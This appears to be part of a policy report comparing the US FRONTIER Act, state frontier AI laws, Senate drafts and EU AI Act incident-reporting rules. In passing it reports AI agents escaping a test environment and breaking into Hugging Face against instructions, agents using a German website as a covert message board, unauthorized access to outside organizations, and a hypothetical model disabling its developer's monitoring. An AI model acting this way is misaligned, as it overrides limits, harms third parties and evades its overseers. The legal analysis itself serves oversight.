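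Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. It had five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same computing threshold as the state laws and a very similar definition of catastrophic risk. But it sorts developers into three tiers, by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

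| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety protocol, yearly audit, registration, quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

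A company must meet both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier. The states apply a single test, more than $500 million in revenue in a year, so different companies count as "large" under the bill and under state law. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $3 billion in training costs over three years would be large under the bill but not under SB 53. A retailer that has $2 billion in annual revenue and spends $300 million building a frontier model would need a safety protocol under SB 53 but not under the bill. If the bill displaced SB 53, neither level of government would require one from the retailer.

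The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could raise but not lower these thresholds by regulation. This limit is strange because the bill also requires the under secretary to account for advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing, which is a reason to lower the thresholds. If a model trained with half the threshold amount turned out to be dangerous, only Congress could bring it under the law.

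### Protocols and audits

Large developers would have to write, publish and follow a safety protocol within a year of enactment. The biggest change from California's SB 53 is that a federal under secretary would set minimum requirements for the protocol, by regulation, within 180 days. The under secretary could therefore reject vague protocols that California arguably has to accept.

The bill's list of subjects is slightly shorter than the states' list of ten. It has no separate item on applying safeguards in response to test results or on the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the people or systems overseeing it. The under secretary could add both by regulation.

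The yearly audit closely follows Illinois's, including the 30-day deadline for publishing a summary. It has the same weakness, since the auditor doesn't judge whether the company's promises were good.

A developer that redacts a published protocol or transparency report would have to send the under secretary the full version, which SB 53 lets the company keep in its own files. The federal ban on false statements would be narrower than California's, covering only those a developer knowingly makes in a transparency report, while SB 53 covers misleading statements about catastrophic risk more generally.

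### A wider definition of an incident

The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement that excludes most events from the state laws. Theft of a frontier model's weights or "loss of control" of a model would be a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. The bill keeps the states' deception category unchanged.

The Hugging Face intrusion would very probably have qualified as a loss of control, since OpenAI's models left their test environment and attacked another company against instructions. Every frontier developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has occurred. If OpenAI learned of the intrusion on July 21, the latest plausible date, its report would have been due on July 24.

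The bill doesn't define loss of control, so it's unclear which incidents would count. If each of the more than 80 escapes that California alleges in its lawsuit counted, OpenAI would have had to report every one, including any trivial ones.

Incident reports would initially need as little detail as those the states require, but the under secretary could require more by regulation, such as the cause of the incident and the safeguards that failed. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

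### Licensed verifiers

The bill would require each very large developer to hire an *independent verification organization*, a private body licensed by the under secretary, to judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate. No state law requires such a check. The verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and its review would cover internal use as well as public releases.

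The verifier would report to the government and the company simultaneously at least every six months, so that the company couldn't negotiate changes first. The company would have 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have seven more to give an opinion on whether that response is enough. The company would also have to send the government a summary of the report's main findings, including the verifier's opinion, within 30 days of receiving the original report.

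These steps do not expressly require the company to carry out the recommendations, though the under secretary's regulations might make some corrections mandatory. The company could reply that it disagrees, and the verifier could dispute that reply. The bill sets fines for denying access, missing deadlines and misrepresenting facts. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

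Safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $50 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes, although many people would refuse that gamble. A verifier could give more weight to extreme harms, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate either the expected benefits or the expected loss for a new model.

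Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only if its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity would probably draw more firms into a risky business, but it would also remove one of their main reasons to be careful, leaving the loss of a license as the biggest threat.

### Emergency orders

The secretary of commerce could order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would have three steps:

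1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

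A company could challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. It could challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A mistaken order could therefore keep a product off the market for more than a month before a judge considered the facts. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

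The same section would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The president could not use an older emergency law instead.

### Fines and state attorneys general

Developers could owe up to $1 million for each violation of the bill's reporting and protocol rules, and each day would count as a separate violation. A company that published its protocol 30 days late could owe $30 million. In California, the same delay might count as one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million. The federal fines would apply to frontier developers of every size, while California's apply only to large ones.

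States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general who opted in could receive incident reports and summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, and could sue for fines and court orders. This would help officials in states such as Alabama, who now have no right to see what developers file in California. Because joining is voluntary, this doesn't conflict with *Printz*.

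But the US attorney general would have priority. A federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause a state's case, which could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to a developer could take over a strong state case and settle it for little money.

### Testing the preemption clause on the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing any rule that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the clause as aimed at state frontier laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The wording would probably affect their provisions as follows:

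| State provision | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety protocol (all three states) | Displaced | It is a disclosure about managing catastrophic risk |
| Following the protocol (all three) | Unclear | It is conduct, not disclosure |
| Risk summaries in transparency reports (all three) | Displaced | They are disclosures about catastrophic risk |
| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use (all three) | Displaced | The clause includes disclosures to a state |
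| Incident reports (all three) | Displaced | The clause names incident reporting |
| Yearly audits (Illinois) | Displaced | The clause names outside audits |
| Registration (New York and Illinois) | Probably displaced | The clause covers registration that relates to reducing catastrophic risk |
| Power to add reporting duties by regulation (New York) | Displaced in the three areas | The clause covers regulations as well as statutes |
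| Ban on misleading safety statements (California) | Unclear | It governs what developers disclose but requires no disclosure |
| Whistleblower protections (California and Illinois) | Probably survive | They govern how a company treats its employees |

The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. If a court read the clause broadly enough to displace the state whistleblower protections too, federal law would not replace them.

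The bill would preserve state laws that don't target AI developers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could therefore continue, because it relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law.

Read literally, the clause covers only state disclosure, audit and reporting rules, so it would not displace a state law that required a specific safeguard or prohibited the release of a dangerous model. It would prevent California from requiring an incident report but not from ordering an emergency shutdown, one of the powers its officials proposed in November. A developer would argue that a state shutdown power conflicts with the federal system of emergency orders, and that the bill protects state rules on the *use* of AI only if they put no substantive obligations on developers. A court could side with either the state or the developer.

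The word "new" is also open to dispute. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new and so remain valid. The sponsors clearly meant to displace those duties too, and the ban supports that reading because it covers *enforcing* state rules as well as adopting them. "New" might instead mean "beyond what federal law requires", but then California could keep any duty that matched a federal one. Congress could resolve the dispute by deleting the word.

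A more practical concern is that preemption would begin before most of the federal duties. The preemption clause has no start date of its own, so it would take effect on enactment. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, states would immediately lose the power to enforce their own versions of these rules. But the under secretary would have until August 28 to create the system for incident reports, and developers would have until March 1, 2028, to publish protocols. A developer could have a serious incident in the first six months and owe no ordinary report to any US government.

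The clause also protects far more companies than the bill regulates, because it covers any organization that builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no computing threshold. For example, a state could not require incident reports about small, specialized models that help design viruses, even though the federal reporting duty would not cover those models. Governor Newsom objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that smaller models might prove just as dangerous as large ones. Under the federal bill, no state could address that risk with a reporting rule.

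### The June draft

The FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone version of part of a much larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte and Trahan released that proposal as a discussion draft in June. It also dealt with workforce development, AI literacy and cybersecurity, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes. Its main frontier provisions, in Rep. Obernolte's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, differ from the July bill's:

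| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who needs a protocol** | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| **Ordinary incident deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Who needs a licensed verifier** | All large developers | Only very large developers |
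| **Emergency orders** | None | Yes |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes, including double back pay | None |
| **State laws displaced** | Those that specifically target AI model development | Those on three subjects |
| **Length of preemption** | Three years | Permanent |

The June draft would have displaced state laws based on the activity they regulated, even where no federal duty replaced them. For example, California's AB 2013 requires developers to post summaries of their training data. A court could easily treat it as a law on model development, which the June draft would have displaced. The FRONTIER Act would displace it only if the disclosure related to catastrophic risk.

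Under the June draft, states could still have regulated the use and deployment of AI. The White House proposed a similar division in its legislative framework. The framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

The line between development and deployment is hard to apply to the three frontier laws, because a safety protocol covers both how a company trains a model and whether it releases it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes only that the draft "could" preempt them. A state would have argued that the transparency reports it requires concern deployment, because only a release triggers them.

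LawAI, a legal research group, called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but argued that Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The July bill moved toward LawAI's position by shortening the list of subjects on which it would displace state rules and adding the emergency orders.

But the July bill also dropped the expiration date on preemption. Under the June draft, SB 53 would have become enforceable again after three years unless Congress acted. Companies that wanted to keep a single national rule would have had to go back to Congress, which could have demanded improvements in return. Under the July bill, preemption would be permanent, so those who think the federal rule is too weak would have to persuade Congress to change it.

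### The Senate draft

In September 2026, Republican Senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, were negotiating a bill with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. Under its central provision, a duty of care, developers would have to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, Stan reports. The negotiators also considered letting the commerce secretary request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

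Under a duty of care, officials would judge whether a developer's precautions were reasonable, so a weak safety protocol could itself be a violation. SB 53 instead lets California fine a large developer that breaks its own protocol, which gives a company some protection if it promises little. The disadvantage of a duty of care is that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a technology that changes every few months, and a company might not learn that its precautions fell short until it was accused of a violation.

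The draft would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. The FRONTIER Act requires the danger to be imminent, but it isn't clear how much danger the Senate draft would require. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

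The draft would override state AI laws, but its text was still unpublished when Stan wrote in mid-September. Without the wording, it is impossible to tell whether SB 53's incident-reporting requirements or whistleblower protections would survive.

### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a law that would go further than the House bills. It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

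Parts of this overlap with the FRONTIER Act, which would give licensed verifiers continuing access to company records and systems and allow emergency orders to stop training, though only if a catastrophe were imminent. Neither House proposal has an equivalent of the waiting period. The waiting period addresses a risk that release rules largely miss, since a developer can use a powerful model for its own research without selling it.

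Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development but would consider a verifiable one that was "truly global" and included China. He also plans to advocate for strong guardrails at both the state and federal levels, which suggests he doesn't see federal action as a reason for states to stop regulating.

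### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act was further along than the others in that it had a bill number and a complete text. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor, and neither chamber appears to have voted on the FRONTIER Act since. The Great American AI Act remained a discussion draft, and Amodei's proposals had not become a bill.

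The Senate talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress. In October, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, released separate principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

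Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will expire and need to be reintroduced. Newsweek reports that Democrats will then hold the majority in both chambers, which probably makes Cantwell's principles more important and Cruz's draft less so. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, so it has a reasonable chance of returning in some form, though perhaps with a different preemption clause.

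### Ways to combine federal and state duties

Congress doesn't have to choose between abolishing the state rules and leaving them alone. For SB 53's incident reports, the main options would work like this:

| Arrangement | Effect on California's reporting rule | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | California can't enforce it | FRONTIER Act |
| Expiring preemption | California can't enforce it for three years | Great American AI Act draft |
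| Floor | California can keep it and demand more than federal law does | Neither House proposal |
| Shared enforcement | California's attorney general can enforce the federal rule | Both House proposals |
| Copies to states | California's attorney general can receive the federal reports | Both House proposals |
| Federal reciprocity | California keeps its rule but accepts a federal report in its place | SB 53 |

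Congress can combine several of these. The FRONTIER Act combines a ceiling with shared enforcement and copies, so states would lose the power to write reporting rules but could still help enforce the federal ones. Their influence would depend on which incidents the federal definition covered. If it left out an important kind, a state could not demand a report or sue over a missing one.

California's incident reports now go to Cal OES, which prepares for emergencies. Under the House proposals, copies would instead go to the attorney general, who would mainly use them in court. Companies might therefore write more guarded reports, and a state's emergency planners would see them only if the attorney general passed them on.

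A federal floor would preserve the most state power and the most duplication. Federal reciprocity, in which a state accepts a federal report as satisfying its own reporting rule, reduces that duplication and leaves the decision to the states. Unlike the other arrangements, it depends on state law, and it matters only if Congress leaves the state's rule in force. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as written, it would displace California's reporting rule.

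### One report under a reciprocity clause

Suppose Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules but removed the preemption clause. In March 2028, a model that a developer is testing escapes and enters another company's server, but nobody is hurt. California's reciprocity clause would work as follows:

1. Before the incident, Cal OES adopts a regulation that recognizes the federal rule. It can do so only if the rule is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The FRONTIER Act's rule should qualify, with its wider definition and a 72-hour deadline instead of 15 days.
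2. The developer declares to Cal OES that it will comply through the federal rule. Without this declaration, it would still have to follow California's procedure.
3. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, the developer learns of the escape.
4. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 9, it files a report with the Commerce Department.
5. California treats the federal report as compliance with SB 53. The developer doesn't have to send Cal OES a copy, although the state attorney general could receive one by opting in to the federal system.

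In New York, the developer would also have to send the state its copy on Thursday. The FRONTIER Act's audits would probably be rigorous enough to meet Illinois's extra condition, since they closely follow Illinois's own audits.

Reciprocity could widen a developer's liability in California. This escape injured nobody, so SB 53's definition would not cover it unless the model had deceived its developer. But once a developer has chosen the federal route, breaking the federal rule also violates SB 53. If the developer missed the Thursday deadline, California could seek a fine over an incident that its own law would not have required the developer to report. A cautious company might therefore decline the federal route and file separate federal and state reports when both are required.

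If Congress or the Commerce Department weakened the federal rule below California's standard, Cal OES would have to withdraw its recognition of the rule, and developers would again owe their incident reports to the state. This recognition covers only incident reports, so even while it lasted, developers would still have to meet California's requirements for safety protocols and transparency reports.

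## How do the European Union and other federations divide these duties?

While Congress is still deciding which duties to centralize, the European Union (EU) divided them in its AI Act of 2024. A central regulator supervises the most capable models, and the 27 member states supervise most of the other AI systems that the act covers.

The EU is a union of sovereign countries, not a federation. Its members created it by treaty and may leave it, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. It has only the powers its treaties give it, and it relies on national police and courts to enforce much of its law. But it divides lawmaking much as a federation does. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state and overrides conflicting national law. The AI Act is based on the EU's power over its internal market, which is roughly equivalent to Congress's power over interstate commerce.

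The EU's AI Act largely prevents member states from adding stricter rules of their own. Under its first recital, they may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the act explicitly allows it. If France passed its own version of California's SB 53, a court would probably set it aside. Enforcement is less centralized because member states share it with the European Commission, the EU's executive. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls this a hybrid model. The split produces two channels for incident reports, one for models and one for the products that companies build with them.

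### Reports about the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU's market or society. The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws, so the EU covers some models that SB 53 leaves out. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is located.

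The developer must report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and "as appropriate" to national authorities, in the wording that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the act's definition of a *serious incident*. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

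- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU definition is much broader than SB 53's list in most respects. It includes serious property damage even if nobody is hurt and the damage is below $1 billion. But as Sidhu and colleagues point out, it covers only harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. California's deception category requires no harm, so a model that secretly disabled its developer's monitoring might be reportable in California but not in the EU.

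Article 55 doesn't define "undue delay" in days. Fixed deadlines come from the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments that general-purpose AI developers can sign. Developers can also show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI signed the whole Code. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has not accepted the Code's timetable, but it still has to report serious incidents.

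A signatory's initial report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyze the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, and describe related patterns the company has noticed, such as data on near misses. The AI Office can therefore learn about near misses, but only as background to an incident that did cause harm.

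These reports would give an official far more information than SB 53's "short and plain statement". The Code lets companies start with incomplete information and record what they don't yet know. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, according to MLex (2025).

The Code also contains the EU's version of a safety protocol, called a Framework. Signatories must give the AI Office the full document, whereas SB 53 lets a company keep the unredacted version in its own files. But the public may see less than in California, because the Code requires companies to publish summaries of their Frameworks and risk reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

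Article 55 has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. It can now fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with €30 billion in revenue, the maximum is €900 million.

### Reports about high-risk systems

The other channel covers *high-risk systems*, which the act defines mainly by their use. Examples include software that screens job applicants, assesses people's credit or controls a safety function in an elevator. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the company that provides the system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the member state where the incident occurred. If the location is unknown, the Commission's draft guidance uses the place of business of the organization using the system,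 according to the law firm Freshfields.

The deadlines are close to those for models:

| | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the deadlines** | Code of Practice | Article 73 |
| **Who reports** | The model's developer | The system's provider |
| **Who receives the report** | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Authority of the member state where the incident occurred |
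| **Disruption of critical infrastructure** | 2 days | 2 days |
| **Serious cybersecurity breach** | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| **Death** | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Other serious harm** | 15 days | 15 days |

The reporting deadlines in Article 73 of the EU AI Act are outer limits, and a provider must report immediately once it has established that its system probably contributed to the incident. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, the same as for models.

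National authorities must also notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it, a requirement that has no equivalent in US law.

This channel is not yet working. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, the start date moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as elevators, it moved from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. The amendment cites late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up their authorities as the main reasons.

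The postponement doesn't mention Article 73, so the reporting duty formally took effect in August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, and until they apply, a company can argue convincingly that it has no high-risk system to report on. Even then, many older systems will remain exempt, because the act covers a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A company that put a hiring tool on sale in November 2027 and never changed it would owe no reports. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

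The European Union also moved some reports from the member states to the center. A company that makes both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure, financial institutions and regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 75* directs the AI Office to pass the information promptly to the member state where the company or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the incident happened. If a chatbot company with a representative in Dublin had a serious incident in Lisbon, the article would require the AI Office to inform Irish officials but would not require it to inform Portuguese ones.

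### One death, two reports

Some incidents belong in both channels. Suppose a Belgian company starts selling software in January 2028 that sorts emergency calls by urgency, a high-risk use. The company builds the software on a US developer's model. After the developer updates the model, the software gives a call in Portugal too low a priority, and the caller dies.

1. On Monday, March 6, the Belgian company learns of the death and suspects its software. It must report to the Portuguese authority immediately, and by March 16 at the latest.
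2. The Portuguese authority notifies the Commission.
3. On Friday, March 10, the Belgian company tells the US developer that the model's update seems to have caused the error. If the developer has signed the Code, its initial report to the AI Office is due by March 20.
4. The developer sends an update by April 17. If it resolves the problem on May 1, its final report is due by June 30.

The Belgian company knows how dispatchers used the software, while the developer knows what changed in the model and which other customers received the update. A Portuguese official who read only the Belgian company's report might order a fix to one product and miss a flaw in dozens of others. The Commission would hold information from both companies, but Articles 55 and 73 don't expressly require anyone to match it.

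If the US developer had made the dispatch software itself, both duties would lead to the AI Office. Portugal would then depend on the AI Office's decision to share the report.

### The Hugging Face intrusion under EU law

OpenAI reported the July 2026 intrusion to the AI Office, although California officials decided that it fell outside SB 53. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the intrusion was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Two passages in the act support that concern.

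The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the company places it on the market, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*. OpenAI was running an internal test, and it mainly blamed a research model that it never released, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, was also involved, so OpenAI could not easily claim that the whole incident involved unreleased models. A developer whose unreleased model escaped and did the same damage alone would have a much better case for not filing a report.

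The Commission could respond that the Code commits signatories to tracking incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and that Article 55 requires developers to address risks that arise from a model's development. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A regulator could say that a test stops being a laboratory exercise once the model attacks an outside company, even if nobody planned the attack. Still, a voluntary code can't widen the act, and a court might read the exemption literally.

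The other weak point is the definition of harm. The intrusion killed nobody and didn't disrupt critical infrastructure, so it was reportable only if it counted as serious harm to property or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The models took data from a production database and used other people's credentials, which gives the Commission some basis for a case. If the accounts they entered held personal data, EU privacy law would strengthen that case. The Code goes further and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. If OpenAI learned of the intrusion on July 21, the latest plausible date, its initial report was due on July 26, a week before the Commission could enforce the rule.

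The definition is harder to apply when a model escapes but causes no damage. TNW makes this point about an earlier incident, in which OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as a message board. Nobody had shown measurable harm, so it was unclear which deadline applied, if any. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, reports that the company had not notified the AI Office, while TNW cites the Commission as confirming that OpenAI had filed a report. A late filing could explain the difference.

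Euractiv also found that OpenAI had filed no official report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm this, and that the agents had done harmless tasks and collected public information. Since the company reported only its most serious known incident without dispute, Euractiv suggests that it may be reading "serious" narrowly. This inference is reasonable, but the act is vague enough that OpenAI may also be right.

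The AI Office could at least request more information, and it did so from OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic received a request because one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act covered the incidents. In November the Commission asked both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter that urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the rules, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The letter's writers worried that the strictest rules depend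 on what companies say about themselves.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* raises the related problem that the EU does not require an independent investigation of an incident. The developer writes the root cause analysis. METR and Redwood Research could study the Hugging Face intrusion only because OpenAI let them.

### Rules in other federations

No other federation has a system like the EU's. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer based in their territory. It found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were binding law. Canada, Switzerland, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates had no duty to report serious incidents from general-purpose AI. The survey is a working paper with data through July 30, 2026.

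The lack of a local frontier developer partly explains these results. A Swiss or Nigerian regulator can't inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, and it has less influence than the EU, whose market few developers would give up. These governments have mostly regulated the organizations they can reach, such as companies that use AI and operators of essential services.

**Germany** is a federation inside the EU, so it has three levels of government. It can't write its own incident rules for frontier models, which are the AI Office's responsibility, but it can choose who receives reports on high-risk systems. A bill that the federal cabinet approved in February 2026 would make the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy, the main authority. Bodies that already oversee particular products, many of which belong to the 16 states, would keep that work. A report about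 an AI-controlled elevator could therefore go to a state office, which would have to notify the Commission.

**Brazil** has the most relevant bill, number 2338 of 2023, which passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the Chamber of Deputies. Schwab and colleagues described Brazil as still legislating in August 2026. Brazil's constitution lets only the national government legislate on information technology and telecommunications, so a state law like SB 53 would be open to challenge. The state of Goiás passed an AI law in 2025, but mainly to promote the technology.

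The Brazilian Senate's version of the AI bill would require companies to report serious security incidents, including those that put people's lives at risk. That wording could cover some near misses that the EU definition leaves out. Regulations would set the reporting deadline. The national data protection authority would coordinate the system, while regulators of banking, health and other sectors would keep their own roles. Fines could reach 50 million reais per violation.

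**India** has no AI law, but since 2022 it has required companies to report listed cyber incidents to the national Computer Emergency Response Team within six hours of noticing them. The list includes unauthorized access to computer systems and attacks on systems related to AI. If a developer's agents broke into an Indian company, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, the company would have to report the break-in long before the EU's Code or any US state law required the developer to report it.

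The Indian rule covers attacks on computer systems, so it probably wouldn't apply if a model deceived its own developer without breaking into anything. National guidelines from November 2025 recommended a database of AI incidents and advised against a separate AI law for now. The national parliament has power over communications and subjects that the constitution doesn't list. Policing belongs to the states, so a state police force might investigate an attack that had to be reported only to a national agency.

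In **Canada**, a 2022 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have required companies responsible for high-impact systems to notify a minister if a system caused material harm or was likely to. The bill died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended at the prime minister's request. Canada's main instrument for advanced generative AI has been a voluntary code from 2023.

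Canada's constitution doesn't assign AI to either level of government. Provinces control property and civil rights, which includes most regulation of business, but the federal government can act on some national problems. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada approved a draft federal law on systemic risk in financial markets that included nationwide data collection. In 2021 it upheld a minimum national price on carbon emissions, which applied in full only where a province's own system was too weak. These cases suggest that Parliament could collect reports on severe AI risks and set minimum standards for the provinces.

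Canada also has a working form of reciprocity, but in the opposite direction from California's. Its federal privacy law gives way to substantially similar provincial laws for most business within the province. The laws of Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia qualify. Quebec and Alberta require companies to report serious data breaches to a provincial commissioner. British Columbia's law for private companies had no such requirement as of 2025, yet the federal government still treated it as substantially similar. A law can therefore pass an equivalence test based on the whole law even if it lacks one important duty. California's clause avoids this problem by comparing the incident-reporting rules themselves.

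The other four federations have less to compare:

| Federation | Which level has the power | In force or proposed | Action by a state or its equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Australia** | The national parliament can regulate most companies, and its laws override state laws | A December 2025 plan set aside mandatory AI safeguards; critical infrastructure operators must report the worst cyber incidents within 12 hours | New South Wales makes its own agencies assess the AI they use |
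| **Switzerland** | The national government can regulate private business; cantons keep the powers it lacks | The government plans to ratify a European AI treaty; critical infrastructure operators must report cyberattacks within 24 hours | Zurich runs a testing program for AI projects |
| **Nigeria** | The national government controls telecommunications and interstate trade; states keep unlisted subjects | Draft rules would put demanding duties on developers; organizations must report cyber incidents within 72 hours | No comparable rule |
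| **United Arab Emirates** | The national government has listed powers; the emirates keep the rest | A nonbinding AI charter from 2024 | Dubai's financial free zone regulates AI that processes personal data |

Schwab and colleagues count Nigeria's draft rules among the most demanding in their sample, and the table's entry reflects their view. If Nigeria enacts the rules, it could go from having no duty to having one of the stricter ones.

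### Where the reports end up

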